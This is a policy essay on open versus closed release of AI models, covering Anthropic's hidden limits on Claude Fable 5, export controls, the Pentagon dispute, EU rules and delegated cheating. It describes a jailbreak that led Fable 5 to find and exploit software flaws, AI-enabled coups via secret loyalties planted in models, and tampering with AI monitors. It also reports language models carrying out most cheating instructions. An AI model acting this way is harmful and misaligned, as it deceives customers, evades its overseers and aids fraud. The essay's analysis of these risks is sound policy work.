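Anthropic was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development and might escape human control. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, suggested that the company with the best model should then stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else use it. Howard had identified a weakness in Anthropic's policy, which restricted other people's research without stopping the company's own. His suggestion was partly a debating point, though, because helping rivals catch up could also speed up the race. According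 to Futurism, Will Brown of the AI startup Prime Intellect felt that Anthropic was telling the public it trusted nobody else to do AI research. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* criticised the company's safety policies as unevenly applied.

Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had abandoned the covert policy by 10 June. The company apologised and admitted that it had "made the wrong trade-off". Public criticism can therefore restrain a closed developer, at least when the public knows what to criticise. The public knew about these limits because Anthropic had described them in the system card. Customers would have struggled to discover them from the answers alone, since a model can give a poor answer for many reasons.

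### Does restriction remove rivals and checks?

A company that withholds its model leaves other companies free to compete. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that since 2023 the number of open-weight models, and of organisations making them, has grown faster than the number of closed ones. It also cites research on one marketplace, where the market shares of open and closed models changed with their relative prices and abilities, as they would if the two were competing.

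Laws that restrict everyone are a more serious threat to competition. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) points out that closed developers can comply more easily with licensing, export controls and liability rules, because they know who uses their models. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for licensing and export controls. The article warns of "digital feudalism", in which small businesses and public agencies depend on a few companies for tools they can't inspect or change. The attacks of 2026 made its view that the best models gave criminals negligible advantages out of date, but its point about compliance still holds.

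Closed release does weaken outside checks. Independent researchers found the flaw in data filtering because the filtered models were public. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues write that an API is often enough for testing how a model answers, but that studying its internal workings requires nearly full access. A developer could give selected researchers that access, but it would then decide who scrutinizes its models.

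### What is known about each kind of misuse

The evidence on whether closed models can be stolen is mixed. LLaMA and Stable Diffusion both leaked, but their developers had already shared the weights or planned to, so neither leak is much evidence of how well a company can guard weights it never shares. The criminals who tried to obtain an unreleased Claude model in 2026 got customers' keys but not the model. Open release would not keep a model from would-be thieves, since they could download it.

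| Who misuses the system? | What is documented? | What rests mainly on argument? |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Many attacks, hundreds of banned accounts, and safeguards that slow attackers down | The number of attacks that closed release prevents |
| The developer and those it favours | Careless testing, permissive rules, unequal access, and hidden limits on AI research | Deliberate attacks, secret control of customers' systems, and the seizure of political power |
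| Anyone who steals or seizes the system | Leaks of models already shared or due for release, stolen keys, and attempts to reach an unreleased model | Theft of a leading closed model and the harm that would follow |

So the evidence that closed release reduces misuse by outsiders is stronger than the evidence that it increases the other two parts. This supports closed release when the concern is ordinary crime. The support is weaker when the feared harm is a rare seizure of power, because we can infer little from the absence of past cases about systems that nobody has built yet.

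### How AI could concentrate power

Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, considered how openness would affect the race to build AI far more capable than people. He used the term broadly, mainly for the prompt publication of code, algorithms and research. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them stay close to the lead and one small group is less likely to monopolise the benefits. Bostrom quotes Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, who in 2015 thought the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI".

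But a close race has its own dangers. Suppose the leading developer needs six months to add and test safety controls. If its rivals are only weeks behind, taking that time would lose it the lead, perhaps to somebody less careful. So would using a safe version of its system that runs a hundred times slower. Bostrom also worries about technologies that make attack much easier than defence. The more people can independently make a destructive microorganism, for instance, the more likely it is that one of them will release it.

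Openness might even help a small group develop advanced AI first. Suppose, with invented figures, that advanced AI requires two discoveries, and that a small laboratory has a 10% chance of making each one while a laboratory twice its size has a 20% chance. If both work in secret, the small laboratory has a 1% chance of making both discoveries and the large one has a 4% chance. If the first discovery is already public, their chances are 10% and 20%, so the large laboratory is only twice as likely to succeed, rather than four times. But when hardware matters more than ideas, openness favours whoever can buy the most computers, so power over AI goes to those who are already wealthy.

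Chatham House, a British policy institute, cites Bostrom's paper when it criticises supporters of closed AI for ignoring the risk of centralised control. Bostrom does discuss that risk, but he also discusses the dangers of a tighter race between AI developers, so he doesn't simply favour openness.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes more specifically how a few people could take power. Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Sufficiently advanced AI could do enough of their work that the plotters no longer need them. Leaders could build a workforce of AI systems that obey them personally, even when their orders are illegal. Somebody involved in training a model could give it a secret loyalty, so that systems later used by an army or a ministry serve that person during a coup. A small group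 could also have sole access to AI capabilities in planning, persuasion or hacking that its opponents can't match.

Closed release contributes most directly to the developer's sole access. Open-weight models limit how long that lasts, since they have recently trailed closed models in hacking ability by several months. But those estimates count from the closed model's release, and its developer could have been using it internally for some time before that. Secret loyalties are a danger with open-weight models too, though outsiders would have a better chance of finding them.

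The case for all three dangers rests on reasoning about future systems. The Fable 5 episode was much milder, but it showed that a developer can make a model work against a customer's wishes without telling the customer. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing powerful capabilities with several independent parties, which would break a monopoly without giving the model to everyone.

### Is open release more democratic?

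Seger, Dreksler and colleagues distinguish four things people call democratising AI: letting more people use it, develop it, profit from it or govern it. Publishing a model helps most with development, because outsiders can study and adapt it. AI Frontiers counted over 140,000 versions derived from Meta's Llama models and 160,000 from Alibaba's Qwen by August 2025.

Publishing a model helps least with governance. Somebody who downloads it can decide what to do with that copy, but the public gains hardly any say over what companies build or which risks they take. One company usually makes the decision to publish. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues add in *Democratising AI* that the public might prefer to restrict some systems, in which case publishing them would be undemocratic. Their example is a drug-discovery tool that could also find new poisons. If only a few licensed researchers could use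 it, everyone could still have the medicines.

Elizabeth Seger, lead author of both papers, has since said that the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. This is compatible with the papers' position, because open weights can stop a few companies from having sole control of AI without giving the public control of it.

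### Are a few companies easier to control?

One reply to worries about concentrated control is that a government can regulate, sue or audit a handful of companies, but not millions of copies of a model. This argument is strong when the concern is ordinary misuse. Regulators had a company to pursue over Grok, for example. Tse and colleagues note that a hosted service can add a hidden mark or label to AI-generated content, whereas people who run an open-weight model can leave it out. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes a similar case for keeping the weights of the most capable systems private, while preserving open release for less capable ones.

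After an open release, the police can still arrest people who commit crimes with a downloaded model, but they have to find each offender separately, often after the harm is done.

The reply is weaker against the developer's own misuse, because having few companies only helps if the government is willing and able to stand up to them. Big companies can influence the rules they must follow. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026), Mowshowitz discussed a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted. It was stronger than an existing proposal, the Frontier Act, in some ways and weaker in others, but it would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing. Companies often propose laws, and this bill would have placed some duties on Anthropic, but regulation that a company drafts for itself is not very independent control.

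Another reply is that open weights spread power unevenly. Moonshot's latest Kimi model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Krikorian. Even heavily compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than the memory of any ordinary computer. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced groups because running them takes money and skill, and these requirements presumably limit honest users too. Most people would have to rent access from a hosting company, which could refuse them just as a closed developer could.

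Open and closed release still differ, because a customer turned away by one host of an open model can try another. A customer rejected by Anthropic can't get Claude from an independent host. Open release therefore spreads power from one company to many companies and well-funded organisations. This increases competition, though it falls far short of giving power to everyone.

### Who profits from restriction, and who from openness?

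Closed developers have a commercial reason to want restrictions. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) describes the pessimistic case for their business, in which OpenAI and Anthropic lost tens of billions of dollars building leading models and competitors then distilled these into cheap open ones. If models become interchangeable, most of the profit will go to other parts of the industry.

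Open models do about a third of the world's AI work but earn only about 4% of the money, according to a Mozilla report that Krikorian cites. Closed models therefore earn around 12 times as much for the same amount of work. A rule that kept businesses from switching to open models would be worth a great deal to closed developers.

Krikorian also remarks that the loudest safety arguments came around the time models became cheap. But according to the same article, Amodei warned Congress about advanced open-source AI three years earlier, and OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 in 2019, when it had no such market to protect. A company may repeat a safety argument because it serves its commercial interests, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

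Decisions where safety and profit conflict are more informative. Anthropic gave up sales by withholding Mythos Preview from the public, though it also got publicity. Thompson has some sympathy with people who call safety warnings marketing, but he still thinks the cautious release was justified. The hidden limits on Fable 5 are harder to defend because they hindered potential rivals.

Supporters of open release have commercial interests too. Thirty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed an open letter in July 2026 warning the US government not to restrict open models too much. Mozilla also signed it. Nine years earlier, Bostrom had described how a company can profit from giving an idea away if it owns something that the idea makes more valuable. Nvidia, for example, makes chips, which anyone running a downloaded model needs.

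| Type of company | What it gains from open weights | How it could abuse its own position |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | More customers for hardware | Sending scarce chips to favoured buyers |
| Cloud firms | Rent from people who can't run large models themselves | Refusing customers, or favouring models it has invested in |
| Companies that publish models | Wide adoption, free improvements and recruits who know its tools | Keeping the best version private, or ending open releases once others depend on them |

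Cloud firms can have interests on both sides. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and runs Claude for it, so it has reason to protect Anthropic's sales. Yet Thompson reports that Amazon appears to have told the government about the Fable jailbreak, so financial interest doesn't always predict what companies do.

Companies that publish models keep more control than the word "open" suggests. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) points out that a few companies decide what to open, when and on what terms, and that developers build their values into the models. A model trained under one government may leave out facts that the government finds sensitive, whether or not anyone can download it. Nobel and colleagues warn that technology giants can use openness to entrench their power. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues describe one way this happens. Outsiders improve a published model, and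 the original developer adds the improvements to its own products.

Open release can also serve national strategy. *Beyond the Binary* notes that Mistral presents its open models as a way for France to gain independence in AI, and Krikorian thinks China uses open models to spread its technology abroad. Users who adopt such a model may still rely on its maker for the next version, but they keep the version they have, a protection that customers of a closed service lack. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) quotes an argument that open weights are probably essential for protecting people from "a reversal in corporate strategy".

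Krikorian expects power to move from models to the software around them, which determines what an AI system can remember, access and do. Two companies could use the same open-weight model, one for a nurses' advice line and the other for telephone scams. If a single company controlled that software, it could lock customers in even though the model was free. The most prominent defenders of open models don't always acknowledge this. Yann LeCun, long Meta's chief AI scientist, called the short-term dangers of proprietary AI "considerably higher than any imagined catastrophe" from misuse of open-source systems, in a statement quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He was thinking of systems that control what people read and see, but a company can build such a system on an open model too.

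### Checks on the developer

If closed release reduces misuse by outsiders but gives the developer more power, the obvious response is to keep the restriction and put checks on the developer. The most useful checks seem to be outside audits, records of internal use, and independent decisions about access.

Outside auditors can test a model before release and check whether a company follows its own rules. AI Frontiers opposes most restrictions on open models but would accept mandatory outside evaluation if necessary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also gives a role to independent third parties. However, the terms of an audit can limit the auditor's independence. When METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI had the right to approve what METR published. An auditor looking for misuse by the company's own leaders would need the right to publish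 without permission, or at least to report to a regulator.

The Singapore document also calls for ways to tell outside authorities when a company's internal use of AI crosses legal thresholds. Audits before release can miss this use, because a company may run a model for months before selling it, or never sell it. A record of what staff ask the model to do would help, if the staff can't edit it.

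Nobody could read every record, but even a small sample might reveal a large operation. Suppose auditors read a random 2% of internal sessions. If an insider's scheme takes 50 sessions, the chance that the auditors see at least one of them is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

If the scheme takes only five sessions, the chance is about 10%. The auditors would also have to recognise the scheme when they read it, and misusers of Claude have shown that an attack can consist of requests that each look harmless. Companies increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, which could let them check every session. But someone who controls both the model and its supervisor could tamper with both, so the Singapore document rightly calls for ways to verify that the supervising systems are trustworthy.

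Somebody also has to act on the records. Before the Hugging Face break-in, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff, but they let the test continue. A rule requiring certain alerts to go to someone outside the team with the power to stop the work might have prevented the attack.

A company's legal form offers some protection. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors clearer legal grounds to put the public good ahead of shareholders' profits. But Seger, Dreksler and colleagues note that this form doesn't require a company to involve the public. They suggest stronger arrangements, such as an oversight board chosen partly by lottery, or a special share that can outvote all the others. A trust would hold the share, and a committee representing the public would decide how to vote it.

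Seger, Dreksler and colleagues propose that a body with members from several interested groups decide which researchers can study a model and how deeply. This would make favouritism harder, and the same idea could extend to security firms and public agencies. But it would also create another group of powerful people whom companies could try to influence, and it might be slow. A committee that took a month over each request would have been useless to Hugging Face in the middle of a break-in, so the body would probably do better to set the rules and hear appeals than to approve every user.

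## When can governments overrule developers?

Auditors and oversight boards can restrain a developer only if the company or the law gives them the power. Governments already have a good deal of power, and in 2026 the US government used it to push Anthropic in opposite directions. In February the Pentagon demanded that the company allow more uses of Claude, and in June the Commerce Department made it cut off users. The June order worked within hours because Anthropic controlled access to the models. The Pentagon did not get the uses it demanded, though it penalized the company for refusing. Neither kind of pressure would have had the same effect if the model's weights had been public.

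### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners with fewer. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic now needed an export licence to share either model with a foreign national anywhere in the world.

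The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including some Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. A letter described by Gizmodo pointed out that American security professionals could no longer use the models for defence. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

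Commerce began to relent on 26 June, when it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than a hundred companies and some government agencies, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Defenders who relied on Mythos 5 had lost access to it for at least two weeks, a noticeable part of a lead of only a few months over open-weight models.

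In return, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious use of its models, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models, according to Lutnick's account in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic's own list is longer and includes early access for officials to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. Some of this extended work Anthropic was already doing, but the government still got a closer view of future releases without passing a law or holding a hearing.

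### What had the jailbreak unlocked?

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, reported that this made the White House worry about China's access. The worry had some basis, because anyone who completely defeated Fable 5's safeguards would have the hacking abilities of Mythos 5.

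Anthropic denied that the technique came anywhere near that. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The flaws the company saw in a demonstration were minor and already known. When Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws in Amazon's report. Even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the exploit demonstration.

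If those tests are right, the marginal risk from the bypass was close to zero. But nearly all the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an incentive to play the problem down. The company says the government at first gave it only verbal evidence, and Zafar notes that Commerce never explained the order. Officials may have known something they didn't share, or they may have overreacted to an alarming report. Outsiders can't tell which, and that is a good argument for publishing the reasons for such orders.

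Anthropic mainly objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Every company's safeguards have such weaknesses, so the same standard would stop almost all new releases. This objection seems right. The UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a far broader failure, but there is no known export order against OpenAI. GPT-5.5 was worse at building exploits than Anthropic's best models, which may explain part of the difference in treatment.

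The company said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. To help settle the dispute, it also trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests.

Anthropic has since started drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate how much a jailbreak lets someone do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily other people could find it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. A government could use such a scale to decide when to step in, though it should probably not leave the scoring to the companies.

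### Is using a hosted model an export?

Export controls are easiest to apply to things that cross a border, such as machine parts, blueprints or software. They can also apply when someone shows controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Someone who uses Fable 5 receives only its answers, not its weights or design.

Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that using a model through a chat page or an API is not an export. Gizmodo quotes his view that Lutnick's letter "is so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all".

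Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies. The best argument for reading the law broadly is that a foreign spy who can direct Mythos 5 through a web page gets much of what the weights would provide. Some of the model's answers, such as a working exploit, are themselves technology. If export law covered only the weights, a company could sell a dangerous capability to anyone abroad as long as it kept the weights in the United States.

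But a broad reading is hard to comply with. Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might have to control all internal tools that pass requests to a restricted model, because a foreign employee could use the model through one of them. A firm might also break the rules unknowingly if one of its programs switched automatically to the newest version of Claude.

Commerce lifted the order after 18 days, which removed the immediate need to settle the question. The next developer to get such a letter will face the same uncertainty and will probably comply first and argue afterwards, as Anthropic did.

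### The Pentagon's demand

In the earlier dispute, a customer wanted fewer limits. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, the Pentagon's contract rules were looser than the rules for the public and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

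In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its restrictions on autonomous killing and surveillance. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what followed. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, called the concerns understandable, but said the department had many other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it.

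The Pentagon also said that it wanted neither use and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. If so, the two sides were mainly arguing over who should set the limits. Both had a reasonable case. Voters can remove a government but not a chief executive, and Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But "lawful" is a weak limit if the law does not yet address what AI can do, and a supplier doesn't normally have to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe.

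Anthropic's limits were also weaker than they sound, because with the Pentagon the company had a contract instead of the usual filters, logs and bans. The court found that Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used its models and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude suppliers who might expose it to dangers such as spying or sabotage. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to see how Claude could be both a threat to the military and essential to it, and the court later made much the same point.

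Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed in early March.

### What the courts did

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, which sent Anthropic to two courts, and the courts disagreed.

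In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. Much of the government's four-page memorandum justifying the measures relied on the claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access to its models after the military had installed them, but the government later backed away from that claim. Officials also had not acted as though they feared sabotage, since they kept negotiating with Anthropic after announcing the ban. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

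Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, defended the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He argued that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a fair reason to buy from another supplier, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon needed to stop its contractors from using Claude in their other work.

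The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, handled the challenge under the other statute, a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, and on 25 September it ruled for the Pentagon, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

This case depended on the meaning of "manipulate" and "deny". The 2018 law covers the risk that somebody will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic said that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilful control and "deny" to mean declining to allow something, neither requiring a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented,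 reading the law as aimed at deliberate subversion through deception.

Henderson also said that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a supply-chain risk if it is able and willing to enforce contract terms that the department finds unreasonably restrictive. CCIA, a technology trade association, is not neutral because it supported Anthropic in the case, but it has good reason to worry about this. Almost every closed developer has a usage policy, and under this ruling the Pentagon could threaten any of them with exclusion for refusing to waive it.

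On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the California ruling.

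Together, the two rulings let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own supply chain but not impose the wider boycott. Neither ruling gives the Pentagon access to Claude without the two limits. But Anthropic's refusal may not have prevented much. If other suppliers accept "all lawful uses", as Hegseth suggested, the military can do the same things with a different model, as Zhipu's staff did when Fable's safeguards hindered them.

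### Why open weights resist such orders

If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 on 9 June, people in many countries would have had copies by the time Lutnick's letter arrived, and Anthropic could not have switched them off. American export rules also generally do not apply to published technology, so a licence requirement would have covered little.

Publishing its model weights would also have weakened Anthropic's position against the Pentagon. A government with its own copy of a model can train away the refusals and ignore the licence. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade. Open weights therefore make it harder for a developer to refuse a government, as well as for a government to cut users off.

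### The July argument over Chinese models

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. According to PPC Land, reports soon followed that parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese models, including a ban on American companies using open-weight ones.

Technology companies replied on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The number of signatories grew from a few dozen to 77 within three days, and a later copy lists more than 200. OpenAI and Google signed, although they keep their best models closed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called Anthropic the most prominent holdout.

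The signatories concede that developers can't control weights after publication. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask the government to avoid premature restrictions, to pay for computing power and shared training resources, and to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying of closed models.

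Amodei replied in a post published by Anthropic on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. His greater fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military domination or repression. He argued that it would make no difference whether such a government published its models, and that the most dangerous model might be trained in secret. His lesser fear was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thought open weights could be riskier than closed ones for such attacks, but that banning businesses from using open-weight models would not help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

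That argument is convincing about misuse, since a ban that forces an American bank to delete Kimi K3 won't make a ransomware gang delete it. A ban could still serve other purposes, such as keeping models with hidden flaws out of sensitive systems, but Amodei says little about those in his post.

Amodei proposed stricter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He did not propose a ban, but the first two measures would still help Anthropic commercially by hurting its Chinese competitors. The tests would apply to Anthropic as well. Amodei also disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders. He fears that people could quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing a defence would take years. He wanted tests to settle such questions in advance,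 but tests are better at measuring what a model can do than at predicting whether attackers or defenders will make better use of it.

### Where the law can still reach

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The same is true of other laws. Governments can act at four main points.

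| Point of control | What a government can do | What escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Require tests or permission before a developer releases weights | Developers in other countries, and every copy already public |
| Hosting | Make companies that run models check customers, filter requests or drop a model | Private copies, and hosts abroad |
| Business use | Forbid companies to use certain models | Criminals and foreign spies |
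| Chips | Restrict sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them | Models that already exist, and smuggled chips |

A government has the most control just before a developer publishes a model's weights, because a single decision then determines whether anyone gets them. But it can stop only developers within its reach. A US ban on American companies publishing weights in 2026 would not have delayed GLM-5.3. Amodei accepts that compulsory testing would have to be global to work and would need China's agreement. He thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten China too.

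Hosting rules reach a lot of ordinary use, but they do least about attackers who can afford their own machines.

Chip controls act earlier, by limiting the ability to train the next model. Amodei considers them the most direct way to keep China behind, because China makes few advanced chips itself. But they may also encourage open release. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Chinese companies short of chips struggle to serve their users while training new models. Publishing the weights lets other people run the models on their own hardware. So a policy meant to slow Chinese AI could make the models China does build easier for everyone to obtain.

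### China's draft controls

Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government can stop its companies from publishing weights. It evidently did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 dangerous enough to block. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI but also for security and control, and Webster thinks Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance them.

Webster thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests is a more plausible reason for the Communist Party to restrict open models than their possible use by dissidents. People often expect the Party to act because of dissidents, but he finds this unlikely because China already monitors its internet closely, regulates AI services hosted in the country, and has developers build some political discipline into the models' weights.

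In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but that foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. The American order in June, by contrast, treated the use of a hosted model as an export. China's draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. It would therefore give Beijing more control over future releases without trying to recall past ones. Until the list is final, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

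### The EU's treatment of open models

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, partly exempts open models. Developers of general-purpose models must normally write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights public, do not have to write this documentation, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

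The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack, whether or not the weights are public. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The Act's original timetable let the European Commission begin enforcing them with fines in August 2026 and gave developers of older models until August 2027 to comply.

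A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can meet these duties. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the code acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, so it encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release and on warning the people who will build on the model. Mistral reportedly agreed to follow the code.

The Act also allows the Commission to ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but this power is much less effective once the weights are public.

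## How do cognitive biases affect misuse and release decisions?

Laws and access rules limit what people can do with an AI model, but people still decide whether to release it, whether to misuse it, and whether to believe its output. Cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment, affect all three decisions. Experiments show fairly clearly that people cheat more when they can give a machine vague instructions, and that AI-written messages fool many readers. There is much less evidence about the biases of people who release models, so the discussion of release decisions draws on research into other risks.

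### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports a series of dice experiments testing whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one US cent for every point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

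The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple program do it. Those who used the program instructed it in one of three ways.

| How people reported the rolls | What a cheat had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | Enter a false number | 95% |
| By writing rules for the program | Specify the false number to report for a given roll | About 75% |
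| By choosing examples for the program to learn from | Pick a set of examples that contained false reports | About 50% |
| By setting a goal for the program | Turn a dial away from "maximize accuracy" and towards "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to use the program. About half did, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first experiment.

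Köbis and colleagues think many people want the extra money but don't want to see themselves as cheats. Delegation creates moral distance, a sense of being removed from the wrong they cause. A person who turns a dial towards profit never has to tell a lie, and can think of the false reports as the program's doing. People who give written instructions can make the same excuse. One participant, quoted in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025), told the machine to do what it thought was right, but added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

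The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone choosing at random would have had about a 14% chance of counting as honest. The fall from 95% to 75% is harder to dismiss. People who wrote rules had to spell out the lie to cheat, yet more of them cheated than when people reported the rolls themselves. Köbis and colleagues had not expected this result, which suggests that delegation makes cheating easier even when the instructions are explicit.

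In a third experiment, which used dice, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for human and machine helpers. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between the two kinds of helper. Across this experiment and a similar one about tax, human helpers carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. The four language models carried out about 95% of these instructions in the dice experiment and 60% in the tax experiment, where cheating took money from the Red Cross. A dishonest person who uses a machine therefore avoids a check that human accomplices sometimes provide. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often.

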